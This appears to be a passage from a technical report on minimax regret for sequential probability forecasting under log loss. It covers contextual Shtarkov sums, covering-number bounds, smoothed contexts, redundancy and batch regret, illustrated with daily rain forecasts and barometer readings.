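The halving strategy also needs a barometer of unlimited precision. A barometer that reads from 950 to 1050 in steps of 0.1 has 1,001 possible readings, which distinguish only 1,002 threshold experts, so ten halvings are enough to tell them all apart. The minimax regret over a year is then ln 1,002, or 6.9, only 1.0 more than if the forecaster knew all 365 pressures in advance and they were all different. The disastrous case therefore requires a source that reacts to the weather and can make arbitrarily fine distinctions.

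### Context trees and the contextual Shtarkov sum

When the context revealed in each round can depend on past outcomes, a full description must specify the context for every possible sequence of past outcomes. Liu and colleagues call this description a context tree, which differs from the trees used in context-tree weighting. In the example, the tree has 1010 at the root, 1020 after rain and 1000 after a dry day. With two possible outcomes per round, a tree for n rounds contains 2^n − 1 contexts.

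Let τ be a context tree and τ(y) the list of contexts that it shows along the outcome sequence y. The contextual Shtarkov sum is

S(τ) = Σ_y M(y | τ(y)).

Each term uses the contexts of its own sequence, as in the right-hand half of the table. Liu and colleagues prove that

R_n(F) = max over τ of ln S(τ)

for every expert set and any finite number of outcomes, including experts whose forecasts depend on the past. A list known in advance corresponds to a tree that shows the same context on every branch of a given round. The maximum over trees therefore includes all such lists, and it can be much larger than the maximum over lists alone.

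For the lower-bound half of the proof, suppose the source commits to a tree τ. Each context then depends only on earlier outcomes, so the forecaster's probabilities p(y | τ(y)) sum to 1 over all sequences, by the same grouping argument as without contexts. The hindsight likelihoods sum to S(τ), so some sequence has regret at least ln S(τ).

The other half of the proof must show that a source gains nothing more by also reacting to the forecasts. Liu and colleagues pass to the dual game, as they do without contexts, so that in each round the source reveals the distribution of the outcome before the forecaster moves. The forecaster's best reply is to announce that distribution. The source therefore already knows each forecast, so its contexts depend only on past outcomes and form a tree. For a given tree τ, the largest expected regret in the dual game is ln S(τ).

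Jia and colleagues extend the equivalence to other losses that are convex in the forecast. A source that fixes its tree before the game and shows it to the forecaster can still force as much regret as one that adapts its contexts to all earlier play.

### The optimal strategy

The optimal strategy, contextual NML, bases its forecasts on the contexts that have actually appeared, because the source may not follow the worst-case tree. For a given history of contexts and outcomes, let W be the maximum, over all context trees for the remaining rounds, of the sum of the hindsight likelihoods M over the possible continuations. After seeing the current context, the forecaster gives each outcome a probability proportional to the value W would have if that outcome occurred.

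If the barometer has only the readings 1000, 1010 and 1020, there are four distinct threshold experts. Consider the case where two days remain. If the first reading is 1010, either outcome leaves two experts that the source can separate on the second day, so W is 2 for both outcomes and the forecast is 1/2. If the first reading is 1000, rain leaves three experts and a dry day leaves one. One more reading allows at most two outcome sequences, so W is 2 after rain and 1 after a dry day, and the forecast of rain is 2/3. The guaranteed regret is then ln 3, compared with ln 4 when the first reading is 1010.

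Without contexts, NML has the same regret on every sequence. The regret of contextual NML can vary between sequences, because some contexts, such as 1000 on the first day, lower the regret that the source can still force.

The proof that the strategy is optimal works backwards through the rounds, as for NML. The only new step is that the source picks the context that maximizes the sum of W over the possible outcomes. At the first round, this sum equals the maximum of S(τ) over all trees, because the source can choose later contexts separately for each outcome.

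This maximum is usually too hard to compute. Liu and colleagues suggest relaxation, which replaces W with a simpler upper bound. This makes the forecasts easier to calculate but weakens the guarantee. For N experts, one such bound is found by adding up the probability that each expert has given to the whole sequence of outcomes so far. Forecasts proportional to this sum are the same as the equal mixture's, so their regret is at most ln N. This regret bound holds however the source picks the contexts, so regret can be unlimited only if the set of experts is infinite.

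### The search for a simpler measure

The theorem gives the exact minimax regret, but finding the worst tree for a rich expert set is seldom practical. Researchers therefore looked for covering numbers that would at least give the right growth rate. The results below concern binary outcomes and experts whose forecasts depend only on the current round's context.

Rakhlin and Sridharan used sequential covers, which approximate the experts only along the paths of a context tree. Let f(c) be the probability of rain that expert f gives in context c. A list of strategies covers the set of experts F on a tree at scale γ if, for every expert f and every outcome sequence y, some strategy in the list stays within γ of f(c_t) in every round t along y. Each tree has a smallest cover at scale γ, and the sequential entropy G(γ) is the logarithm of the largest of these covers' sizes over all trees.

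Allowing the approximating strategy to depend on y can greatly shorten the list. One of Rakhlin and Sridharan's examples has an expert for each of the 2^n outcome sequences. Each expert forecasts 1/2 as long as the outcomes match its sequence and 1/4 after the first mismatch. Whatever the outcomes, its forecasts are a run of 1/2s followed by 1/4s, so n strategies, one for each possible run length, reproduce every expert exactly. The minimax regret is therefore at most ln n, whereas the 1999 method of Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi needs exponentially many strategies.

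Sequential complexity also identifies the sets of experts for which no forecaster can make worst-case regret per round approach zero. Attach a number to each node of a context tree. The experts shatter the tree at scale β if, for every outcome sequence, some expert's forecast is at least β/2 above the node's number on each rainy day and at least β/2 below it on each dry day. Rakhlin and Sridharan prove that, when the same contexts are available in every round, minimax regret grows more slowly than n if and only if, at each scale, there is a limit on the depth of the trees that the experts can shatter. Threshold experts have no such limit because they shatter the halving tree, which can be arbitrarily deep.

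For the growth rate, Rakhlin and Sridharan relied on truncation, the clipping of forecasts described earlier, which raises the regret by at most 2nδ. They tested the method on linear experts. Here a context is a vector c of length at most 1, an expert is another such vector w, and its forecast of rain is (1 + ⟨w, c⟩)/2, where ⟨w, c⟩ is the inner product. The vectors may have infinitely many coordinates, in which case they form the unit ball of a Hilbert space. Truncation gives a regret bound of about √n/δ + nδ, which is of order n^(3/4) at the best δ. Rakhlin and Sridharan also found an explicit algorithm with a smaller regret, of order √(n ln n). It fits w to past data with a penalty that rises to infinity as the length of w approaches 1, which keeps its forecasts away from 0 and 1 without a fixed cut-off.

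No algorithm can improve much on this. Liu and colleagues consider n contexts of length 1 at right angles to one another, as if each day brought a reading from a new instrument. For any outcome sequence, an expert can put a weight of 1/√n on each context, positive for rainy days and negative for dry ones. It then gives every outcome a probability of (1 + 1/√n)/2. Summing over the 2^n sequences shows that the minimax regret is at least

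n ln(1 + 1/√n),

which is 18.6 for a year and close to √n for large n. The forecaster can know all the contexts in advance and still face this regret.

### Bounds without truncation

Bilodeau, Foster and Roy (2020), in *Tight Bounds on Minimax Regret under Logarithmic Loss via Self-Concordance*, removed the truncation by using the way the curvature of the logarithm changes with its slope. Their bound is

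R_n(F) ≤ min over γ > 0 of [4nγ + 3.23 G(γ)].

If G(γ) grows as γ^(−s), the two terms balance at γ = n^(−1/(s+1)), and the regret is at most of order n^(s/(s+1)). The proof shows that a strategy achieving this bound exists but does not construct one.

This rate is exact for Lipschitz experts, whose contexts are lists of s measurements between 0 and 1 and whose forecasts never change by more than the largest change in any measurement. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the matching lower bound with contexts drawn independently from one distribution and outcomes drawn from one of the experts. An adversary who chooses the contexts and outcomes therefore cannot make regret grow faster than this kind of random source can.

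The sequential entropy of linear experts grows as γ^(−2), up to logarithms, which gives a regret bound of order n^(2/3), but the explicit algorithm achieves about √n. Lipschitz experts with two measurements have the same entropy growth, and their regret is of order n^(2/3). Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that sequential entropy alone cannot determine the growth rate of regret. Liu and colleagues compare linear experts with an even more similar class, experts that forecast |⟨w, c⟩|. The two classes have covering numbers of the same order, but the minimax regret of the second grows as n^(2/3).

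The reason may be that a cover that measures distance in plain probabilities treats errors of the same size alike, although their effect on log loss depends on the true probability. If the true chance of rain is 0.5, a forecast of 0.51 adds 0.0002 to the expected loss. If the true chance is 0, a forecast of 0.01 adds 0.01, fifty times as much.

The contextual Shtarkov sum gives a shorter route to a sharper bound of the same type. Take a cover at scale α and replace each of its forecasts v by (v + α)/(1 + 2α). An expert's probability for an outcome is then at most 1 + 2α times that of a strategy in the new list. Over n rounds the factor is at most (1 + 2α)^n, so S(τ) is at most (1 + 2α)^n times the number of strategies. Taking logarithms, Liu and colleagues obtain

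R_n(F) ≤ min over α > 0 of [n ln(1 + 2α) + G(α)],

which reduces both constants but leaves the growth rate unchanged.

Jia and colleagues changed the measure of distance instead. Their square-root entropy compares square roots of probabilities, so a change from 0 to 0.01 counts as about 14 times as large as one from 0.5 to 0.51. With contexts, they take the largest square-root entropy over all context trees, and their upper bounds keep the same form. If the entropy grows as α^(−r), the upper bound on regret is of order n^(r/(r+2)) for r up to 2 and n^((r−1)/r) for larger r. They also prove a matching lower bound for r up to 2, which they did not have for the game without contexts.

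Both groups call their exponent p, but the exponents belong to different entropies, written s and r here, and cannot be compared directly. If two probabilities differ by at most γ, their square roots differ by at most √γ, so r is never more than 2s. When r equals 2s and is at most 2, the two rates agree, because 2s/(2s + 2) = s/(s + 1). For linear experts r is only 2, although s is also 2, and the square-root method therefore gives the correct rate:

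| Experts | s | Bound from sequential entropy | r | Bound from square-root entropy | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz, one measurement | 1 | n^(1/2) | 2 | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| Linear, Hilbert ball | 2 | n^(2/3) | 2 | n^(1/2) | n^(1/2) |
| Lipschitz, two measurements | 2 | n^(2/3) | 4 | n^(3/4) | n^(2/3) |

The rates in the table omit constants and logarithmic factors. The older method is better in the last row. Jia and colleagues show that their upper bound for r above 2 is the best possible in general, because it is exact for some sets whose forecasts all lie between 7/16 and 9/16. Square-root entropy therefore determines the growth rate only up to r = 2.

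### Contexts from spread-out distributions

None of these measures helps with threshold experts, because their minimax regret is n ln 2. Bhatt and colleagues instead restrict the source of the contexts. In each round, the context is drawn from a distribution that may depend on everything so far. This distribution must be σ-smooth, meaning that it gives no set of contexts more than 1/σ times the probability that a fixed base distribution gives it. With σ = 1, every context comes from the base distribution, and as σ approaches 0, the restriction disappears. The outcomes remain arbitrary, and the regret is averaged over the random contexts.

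Suppose the base distribution is uniform from 950 to 1050 hectopascals and σ is 0.01. The source must spread each reading over a total width of at least 1 hectopascal. After seven halvings, the remaining range of thresholds is only about 0.8 hectopascals wide, so the source can no longer guarantee that a reading falls inside it.

Bhatt and colleagues turn this idea into a bound by comparing the game with one in which the forecaster receives a finite list of possible contexts in advance. One can generate a σ-smooth context by drawing repeatedly from the base distribution and keeping each draw with a probability that depends on its value and averages σ. The chance that k draws all fail is (1 − σ)^k. If the forecaster draws k contexts for each round beforehand, the actual contexts are very likely to be among these kn draws. The minimax regret is therefore at most

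the minimax regret for a list of kn contexts + n²(1 − σ)^k.

Threshold experts can differ in at most kn + 1 ways on a list of kn pressures, so the first term is at most ln(kn + 1). Over a year with σ = 0.01, setting k = 1,404 gives a bound of 13.2, compared with 253 for an unrestricted source. For sets with VC dimension d, the regret is at most of order d ln(n/σ). Bhatt and colleagues construct a mixture that achieves this bound. They also give a faster algorithm, which repeatedly finds the expert that best fits the past data plus some artificial random data, but its regret bound is much larger, of order n^(4/5)√(d/σ) up to logarithms.

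### When the base distribution is unknown

The forecaster can draw a list in advance only if it knows the base distribution. In *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, Liu and Roy (2026) study the case where it does not. They assume that one expert in F generates the outcomes, and define regret as the forecaster's expected excess loss over that expert. This is what this report calls redundancy, so their upper bounds give no guarantee for arbitrary outcomes.

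Their algorithm divides the game into blocks. At the start of each block, it builds a finite list of experts that approximates F on the contexts seen so far. It moves the experts' forecasts slightly away from 0 and 1, then starts a new mixture of them with equal weights. If the context distributions depend only on past contexts, not on past outcomes, a simpler algorithm that follows the best-fitting expert on such a list needs only a weaker kind of approximation.

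For sets with about d parameters, the regret is at most of order √(dn/σ), up to logarithms. For N experts the bound is √(n ln N/σ), but the equal mixture already guarantees regret of at most ln N on every sequence of contexts and outcomes, so the new bounds matter for infinite sets. Even for infinite sets, the guarantee can be weak over short horizons. With d = 1, σ = 0.01 and 365 daily forecasts, √(dn/σ) is 191 before constants and logarithms, not far below the uniform forecaster's 253.

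Much of this cost is unavoidable. Liu and Roy show that for some sets with d parameters every algorithm has a regret of at least

the smaller of C₁√(dn(1 − σ)/σ) and C₂n,

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. The lower bound holds even though an expert generates the outcomes, and arbitrary outcomes could only make the forecaster's task harder. The upper bound of order d ln(n/σ) for a known base distribution allows arbitrary outcomes. Knowing where contexts tend to fall can therefore reduce the growth of regret from √n to ln n. Whether a forecaster without that knowledge can achieve similar guarantees for arbitrary outcomes is an open question.

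## Why minimax regret is used as the benchmark, and the objections

A forecaster can know the minimax regret of an expert set and still doubt that it is the right thing to aim for. The argument for using it as the benchmark has four premises:

1. Log loss is the right penalty for a probability forecast.
2. The forecaster may not assume anything about how the sequence arises.
3. A total loss means little until we compare it with the losses of a reference set of experts.
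4. A guarantee should hold on every sequence.

Together, these make the largest value of ln [M(y)/p(y)] over all sequences the quantity to minimise. By Shtarkov's theorem, no strategy can guarantee regret below R_n(F), and NML guarantees exactly R_n(F), so forecasters can use this value as a fixed benchmark for any other strategy. For example, over a year of rain forecasts against constant experts, no strategy could improve on the guarantee of the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) rule by more than 0.32. The mathematics is not in dispute, so the objections concern the premises.

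### Log loss and the confident error

Under log loss, one mistake can outweigh a year of good forecasts. Suppose forecaster A gives the actual weather a probability of 0.9 on 364 days and 10^(−20) on the remaining day, perhaps because of a software fault. Forecaster B gives the actual weather 0.8 every day. A's total loss is 84.4, including 46.1 from the one bad day, while B's is 81.4. Under the Brier score, A does much better, with a total of 4.6 against B's 14.6.

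In compression and betting, the large penalty corresponds to a real loss. A's bad day adds 66 bits to the compressed file, and a gambler who bet in proportion to A's probabilities would be ruined. The penalty has no such direct interpretation for public weather forecasts. Someone who cares about the usual quality of the forecasts and can tolerate a rare blunder has good reason to prefer the Brier score, and minimax regret under log loss is then the wrong benchmark.

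A forecaster scored by log loss can avoid very large losses with a small adjustment. If A replaces each forecast with 99% of that forecast plus 1% of the uniform one, its loss on any day is at most 5.3. The change adds at most 0.01 to any day's loss, or 3.7 over a year, and lowers A's total from 84.4 to 45.3.

The unlimited penalty also distorts the comparison with experts. An expert that forecasts very well on 364 days and is certain of the wrong weather on the other has an infinite loss, so it cannot be the best expert for that record. Low regret therefore does not show that the forecaster matched this expert on the 364 good days. Including a version of the expert with the same 1% protection in F corrects this.

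### The price of assuming nothing

One objection to minimax regret is that it ignores what forecasters usually know about their source. The loss is small with constant experts and two outcomes, where assuming that one of the experts generates the data improves the best guarantee by only about half a nat. Boucheron and colleagues note that the guarantees with and without such an assumption usually have the same order of magnitude for smooth parametric families with finitely many outcomes, and even for renewal processes.

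Trusting a wrong assumption can lead to more regret. Feder and Polyanskiy (2021), in *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, describe a result of Grünwald and de Rooij about forecasters that use a slightly modified version of the best-fitting expert so far in each round. Suppose the outcomes are daily counts and the experts are Poisson distributions, whose variance equals their mean. If the counts really are Poisson, such a forecaster's expected regret grows as ½ ln n, the best possible rate. If the counts are independent but their variance is c times their mean, the expected regret grows as (c/2) ln n. With c = 4, the leading term over a year is 11.8 instead of 2.95. A worst-case guarantee of order ½ ln n would have held for both kinds of data.

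In other problems, a forecaster who makes no assumptions can face a minimax regret too large to be a useful guarantee. This can happen with threshold experts when an opponent picks the contexts, or when outcomes have no upper limit. The forecaster then needs some restriction on the source or the experts.

### Low regret against poor experts

Suppose it rains on 36 days of a year, and F contains only two constant experts, with rain probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. The better one loses 253. An equal mixture of the two has an excellent regret of at most ln 2, so its total loss is at most 253.7. The KT rule competes with all constant experts, and its regret bound is 3.64, about five times as large. But the best constant expert for this record loses only 117.6, so the KT rule loses at most 121.2.

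A forecaster with a better regret guarantee than another can still have twice the loss if its experts fit the data badly. Minimax regret cannot be used to choose the set of experts F, because it is lowest when F contains a single expert.

Minimax regret does measure how much a larger set of experts raises the guaranteed bound on regret. Moving from two experts to all constant experts raises the bound by about 3 nats, but in this example it lowers the loss by more than 130 nats. A forecaster unsure which set to use can average the two strategies' joint distributions with equal weights. Its loss is then at most ln 2 above that of the better strategy, which gives a total of at most 121.9 nats here.

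### How rare is the worst case?

A guarantee for every sequence suits someone with one sequence to encode or bet on. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi equate worst-case regret with a code's worst-case redundancy in compression. Low average redundancy over other people's files does little for a user whose own encoded file is much too long. But if the worst case almost never happens, a forecaster might sensibly accept high regret on a few unusual sequences in return for very low regret on the rest.

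*Optimal Sequential Probability Assignment for Individual Sequences* (Weinberger, Merhav and Feder, 1994) shows that this exchange is largely impossible. Its bound holds for "most" sequences and covers finite-state experts, whose forecasts depend on the current state of a machine with finitely many states. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a version for constant experts and two outcomes in Theorem 9.6.

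They sort the 2^n records into n + 1 frequency types, where type j contains the records with exactly j rainy days. For a small number ε, call a record easy for forecaster p if its regret there is at most

½ ln n − ln(1.48/ε).

Let a_j be the share of the records of type j that are easy. The theorem rests on the inequality

a_0 + a_1 + ... + a_n ≤ nε,

so the average share is less than ε, and at most nε/δ types have a share above δ.

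The proof again adds up probabilities. All C(n, j) records of type j have the same hindsight likelihood M, and by Stirling's formula, C(n, j) M is at least 1/(1.48√n). The forecaster assigns each easy record of type j a probability of at least M × 1.48/(ε√n), which is then at least 1/(nε C(n, j)). The easy records of type j therefore have a total probability of at least a_j/(nε). Summed over j, these totals cannot exceed 1, which gives the inequality.

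Over a million days, the minimax regret is 7.13. With ε = 0.01, a record is easy if its regret is at most 1.91. Whatever the forecaster does, fewer than 1% of the records in an average type are easy, and at most 100,000 of the 1,000,001 types have more than 10% easy records. Over one year, the result is much weaker. With ε = 0.1, it limits only how many records have a regret of 0.25 or less, far below the minimax value of 3.20. The result is most useful for showing how fast regret must grow. If ε shrinks as 1/ln n, the threshold for an easy record is only about ln ln n below ½ ln n, so no forecaster's regret can grow noticeably more slowly than ½ ln n on most records of most types.

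"Most" here means most by weight, with equal weight for each frequency type and for each record within a type, rather than most by number of sequences. Laplace's rule assigns this same distribution to records. The choice of weighting matters for the uniform forecaster. Its regret is at most about 2 on the 95% of possible million-day records that have between 499,000 and 501,000 rainy days, but these records belong to only 0.2% of the types. On a record with 100,000 rainy days, its regret is about 368,000.

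Counting types equally makes sense for a forecaster with no idea how often it rains. A forecaster who knows the frequency is very close to one half should count sequences instead, and the worst-case benchmark is too pessimistic for them.

### Equal regret on plausible and implausible sequences

NML has the same regret on every record, including those that nobody expects. In a desert, its regret is the same for a year of daily rain as for a dry year. A forecaster might prefer lower regret on plausible records, even if that means higher regret on others.

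A variant of NML allows this. *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* gives each expert a penalty ρ(f), sometimes called a luckiness function, and makes the probability of a record y proportional to

max over f of f(y) e^(−ρ(f)).

If the sum of these values over all records is S_ρ, the regret against expert f is at most ln S_ρ + ρ(f).

In the two-day game with all constant experts, a penalty of ln 2 on experts with a rain probability above 1/2 lowers the value for two rainy days from 1 to 0.5 and leaves the other three at 1, 0.25 and 0.25. The sum falls from 2.5 to 2. The regret is then 0.693 on every record except two rainy days, where it is 1.386, compared with 0.916 on every record under NML. The penalties express a belief about which experts will do well, but even if that belief is false, the regret is guaranteed to be at most ln S_ρ plus the penalty.

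### Redundancy: when an expert generates the sequence

The oldest alternative to minimax regret assumes that some expert in F is the true source. Minimax redundancy is

C_n(F) = min over p of max over f of E_f ln [f(Y)/p(Y)],

where E_f is the average over sequences Y drawn from f. It answers a different question: how much does a forecaster lose on average by not knowing which expert is right, given that one of them is? This is the better question for someone compressing the output of a device whose behaviour is known except for a few settings.

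No formula as simple as the Shtarkov sum gives the answer, but the regret-capacity theorem, which dates from the 1970s, describes it. For weights w on the experts, let p_w be the mixture forecaster and let

I_w = Σ_f w_f E_f ln [f(Y)/p_w(Y)].

I_w is the mutual information between the expert and the sequence, which measures how much we can learn from the sequence about which expert produced it. By the theorem, C_n(F) is the largest value of I_w over all weights.

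*The Conditional Regret-Capacity Theorem for Batch Universal Prediction* (Bondaschi and Gastpar, 2025) gives a short proof of a more general version. For any forecaster p, the average of its expected excess losses, weighted by w, equals I_w plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_w from p. The divergence is never negative, so p's largest expected excess loss is at least I_w. To show that a mixture can achieve this bound, let w be the weights that maximize I_w. If the expected excess loss of the mixture p_w against some expert were above I_w, moving a little weight to that expert would increase I_w, which is already at its maximum. The mixture's expected excess loss is therefore at most I_w against every expert.

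A forecaster with a low average excess loss can still lose heavily on sequences that occur often. In the two-day rain game, the minimax redundancy is ln(17/8), or 0.754, and the forecaster that achieves it puts weight 15/34 on each of the two certain experts and 2/17 on q = 1/2. It gives probability 8/17 to each record without a change of weather and 1/34 to each of the other two. If q = 1/2 generates the weather, this forecaster loses 2.140 more than the true expert on half of the records and 0.633 less on the other half, for an average of 0.754. Its worst-case regret is 2.140, more than twice the minimax regret of 0.916 that NML achieves.

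Much of the difference between the two criteria arises because regret compares the forecaster with the expert that fits the record best, while redundancy compares it with the expert that generated the record. In a smooth family with k parameters, the best-fitting expert's loss is about k/2 nats lower on average than the generating expert's when n is large, because the best-fitting expert also fits the random variation. This accounts for the half nat in the rain problem.

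The names can cause confusion, since some authors use "minimax regret" for redundancy. Aggarwal (2026), in *Sharp Minimax Regret for Infinite-Memory Logistic Prediction*, does so and points out the difference in comparator. The paper studies yes-or-no events that depend on all past values of a random input, where the influence of the input j rounds back is unknown but has a size of at most r_j. If the r_j have a finite sum, the minimax value is at most half of

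Σ_{j=1}^{n} ln(1 + (n − j + 1) r_j²),

and at least a constant multiple of this sum, where the constant depends on the bound on the sum of the r_j. An input with a small r_j costs little even if the forecaster never estimates its influence accurately.

Some researchers have tried to bound the regret of individual runs while still assuming a random source. *Online Prediction of Stochastic Sequences with High Probability Regret Bounds* (Frey, Manton and Zhu, 2026) replaces a bound on expected regret of order n^(−1/2) with one of order n^(−1/2) δ^(−1/2) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to 0.01% therefore makes the bound ten times as large. Frey, Manton and Zhu prove that the power of δ cannot be improved without further assumptions.

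Bondaschi and Gastpar also discuss a scale that runs from the average to the worst case. For α > 1, the α-regret of p against expert f is

[1/(α − 1)] ln Σ_y f(y) [f(y)/p(y)]^(α−1).

As α approaches 1, it approaches the expected excess loss, and as α grows, it approaches the largest excess loss on any sequence that f can produce. For NML against the expert q = 1/2 in the two-day game, it rises from 0.223 near α = 1 to 0.446 at α = 2 and approaches 0.916 as α grows. Someone who considers the average too lenient and the worst case too strict can choose an intermediate α.

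### When the source lies outside the expert set

Redundancy assumes that F contains the truth, which is seldom the case. Feder and Polyanskiy study a criterion with a separate set Φ of possible sources:

min over p of max over P in Φ of max over f in F of E_P ln [f(Y)/p(Y)].

The forecaster is compared with the expert that does best on average under the source P. If Φ = F, the value is the minimax redundancy. If Φ contains every distribution over sequences, it includes those that put all their probability on one sequence, so the value is the minimax regret. Between these extremes, Φ can contain all sources that draw each outcome independently from any one fixed distribution. Feder and Polyanskiy call the value in this case PAC regret, after the "probably approximately correct" model of learning.

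PAC regret is the better criterion for repeated measurements of a stable process that nobody has modelled correctly. For constant experts and rain it equals the redundancy, because every independent source with a fixed chance of rain is one of the experts. The case that Feder and Polyanskiy solve is Gaussian. Each outcome is a list of d numbers, and each expert gives them independent Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and its own list of means. The lists of means fill a bounded region of volume V. Up to terms that vanish as n grows, the three values are:

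| Possible sources | Criterion | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The experts in F | Minimax redundancy | (d/2) ln(n/2πe) + ln V |
| All independent, identically distributed sources | PAC regret | (d/2) ln(n/2πe) + ln V |
| All sources | Minimax regret | (d/2) ln(n/2π) + ln V |

Allowing the data to come from a distribution outside the model barely raises the minimax regret here, and allowing arbitrary sequences raises it by another d/2 nats, where d is the number of unknown means. That increase is half a nat for one mean and 50 nats for a hundred, but it does not grow with the horizon.

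Neither of the usual strategies, NML and the Jeffreys mixture, achieves the PAC value. NML guarantees only the minimax regret. Feder and Polyanskiy construct a forecaster with extra protection against sources that occasionally produce very large numbers. It achieves both the PAC value for independent data and, up to a vanishing term, the minimax regret on arbitrary sequences.

Sources outside F add so little because they also hurt the experts. The forecaster's expected excess loss over expert f is the divergence of p from P minus the divergence of f from P. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, write the minimax value as

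max over w of [I_w − Σ_P w_P D(P‖F)],

where w now gives weights to the sources in Φ, and D(P‖F) is the divergence of the closest expert from P. A source far from every expert may be hard to learn, but the subtracted term is large. If it sometimes produces an outcome that every expert considers impossible, that term is infinite, and the best weights ignore the source.

Feder and Polyanskiy use this idea to bound the value between the redundancy of F and that of a slightly larger set, which contains the possible sources close to F. The two bounds are often nearly equal, but in one of their examples they leave the growth rate of the regret undetermined. Each outcome in that example is an infinite list of numbers with Gaussian noise. Only the first mean can differ from zero under the experts, while the later means can also take small values under the sources. The redundancy of F grows as ln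 n, but adding the sources within any fixed distance of F raises the growth to (ln n)².

The choice of criterion can matter far more with side information, and Feder and Polyanskiy give threshold experts as their example.

### Regret after training

Developers train a language model on many texts and then judge it by its predictions on new ones. Its losses early in training matter little to its users, but cumulative regret counts them in full. Bondaschi and Gastpar (2026), in *Batch Universal Prediction via Conditional Additive Smoothing*, study a simplified version of this situation. One expert f independently generates b training sequences, written X, and a test sequence Y, all of length n. The forecaster sees X and pays only for Y, and the minimax batch regret is

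min over p of max over f of E_f ln [f(Y)/p(Y | X)].

With b = 0 this is the minimax redundancy, and with n = 1 it is the expected excess loss on the next outcome. The regret-capacity theorem still holds, but with the mutual information between the expert and Y conditional on X. When the best weights exist, the optimal forecaster is a mixture with weights already updated on the training data.

For constant experts with two outcomes and probabilities bounded away from 0 and 1, rules that add a fixed constant to each count have a batch regret of about

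½ ln(1 + 1/b).

The formula follows from how redundancy, the expected excess loss, grows with the number of rounds. Over all (b + 1)n rounds it is about ½ ln((b + 1)n) plus a constant, and over the bn training rounds it is about ½ ln(bn) plus the same constant. The difference is about ½ ln(1 + 1/b), which does not depend on n. It is 0.347 after one training sequence, 0.048 after ten and 0.005 after a hundred. Bondaschi and Gastpar prove in their 2025 paper that no forecaster can do noticeably better when b and n grow together.

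Probabilities close to 0 or 1 make the problem slightly harder. If rain is so rare that the training data contain only a few rainy days, the KT rule's constant of 1/2 is a little too small. With many training sequences, the best constant is about 0.509, which Krichevsky had found for predicting a single outcome. Vituri and Feder extend the single-outcome problem to sources outside F, again by subtracting a penalty for the distance from the closest expert.

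Batch regret is the better measure of how well a trained forecaster will do on new data, but only if those data come from the same source as the training data. If the training and test sequences are arbitrary, the training data do not improve the worst-case guarantee. Whatever the training data, the forecaster's probabilities for the possible test sequences must sum to 1, so its worst-case regret on them is at least R_n(F). After ten years of training data, the batch regret for the next year of rain forecasts is about 0.048, while the worst-case regret is still 3.20.

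### Confidence sequences from regret bounds

A regret guarantee is also useful to statisticians who don't make forecasts. Suppose an expert f* in F generates the data, and a statistician wants to identify it. A confidence sequence is a set of candidate experts, updated after every round, that contains f* in all rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. An ordinary confidence interval has its stated reliability only at a sample size fixed in advance, so it can mislead someone who checks it daily and stops when the result is convenient.

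The method in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis* needs a strategy p whose regret after n rounds is at most B_n on every sequence. After each round, the set contains every expert whose total loss exceeds that of the best expert by at most

B_n + ln(1/δ).

To see why this works, split the excess loss of the true expert into two parts:

ln [M(y)/f*(y)] = ln [M(y)/p(y)] + ln [p(y)/f*(y)].

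The first part is the regret of p, which is at most B_n. The ratio in the second part is the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets according to p at odds that are fair under f*. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the second part stays below ln(1/δ) in every round, and the true expert stays in the set.

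The KT rule's bound, ½ ln n + ln 2, holds at every horizon, so it can serve as B_n. For δ = 0.05 and a year of data, the allowed excess is 3.64 + 3.00 = 6.64. If 36 of the 365 days were rainy, the set contains the constant experts with rain probabilities from 5.1% to 16.5%. The usual 95% interval for a single date, from 6.8% to 12.9%, is narrower, but it is not valid if it is checked daily.

The proof uses only the fact that a strategy with this regret exists, so the statistician never has to run it. A strategy that would take far too long to compute is therefore as useful as a simple one, which removes one of the main practical objections to minimax strategies.

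A smaller regret bound gives a narrower set. *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (2026) gives the width for estimating a mean as about √((ln(1/δ) + B_n)/n), up to a constant factor. With regret of order ln n, the width shrinks slightly more slowly than the best possible rate, which requires regret of order ln ln n. A mixture associated with Herbert Robbins achieves regret of order ln ln n on typical sequences, but its regret may grow in proportion to n on others. For bounded data, the paper obtains regret of order ln n on every sequence and of order ln ln n with probability 1.
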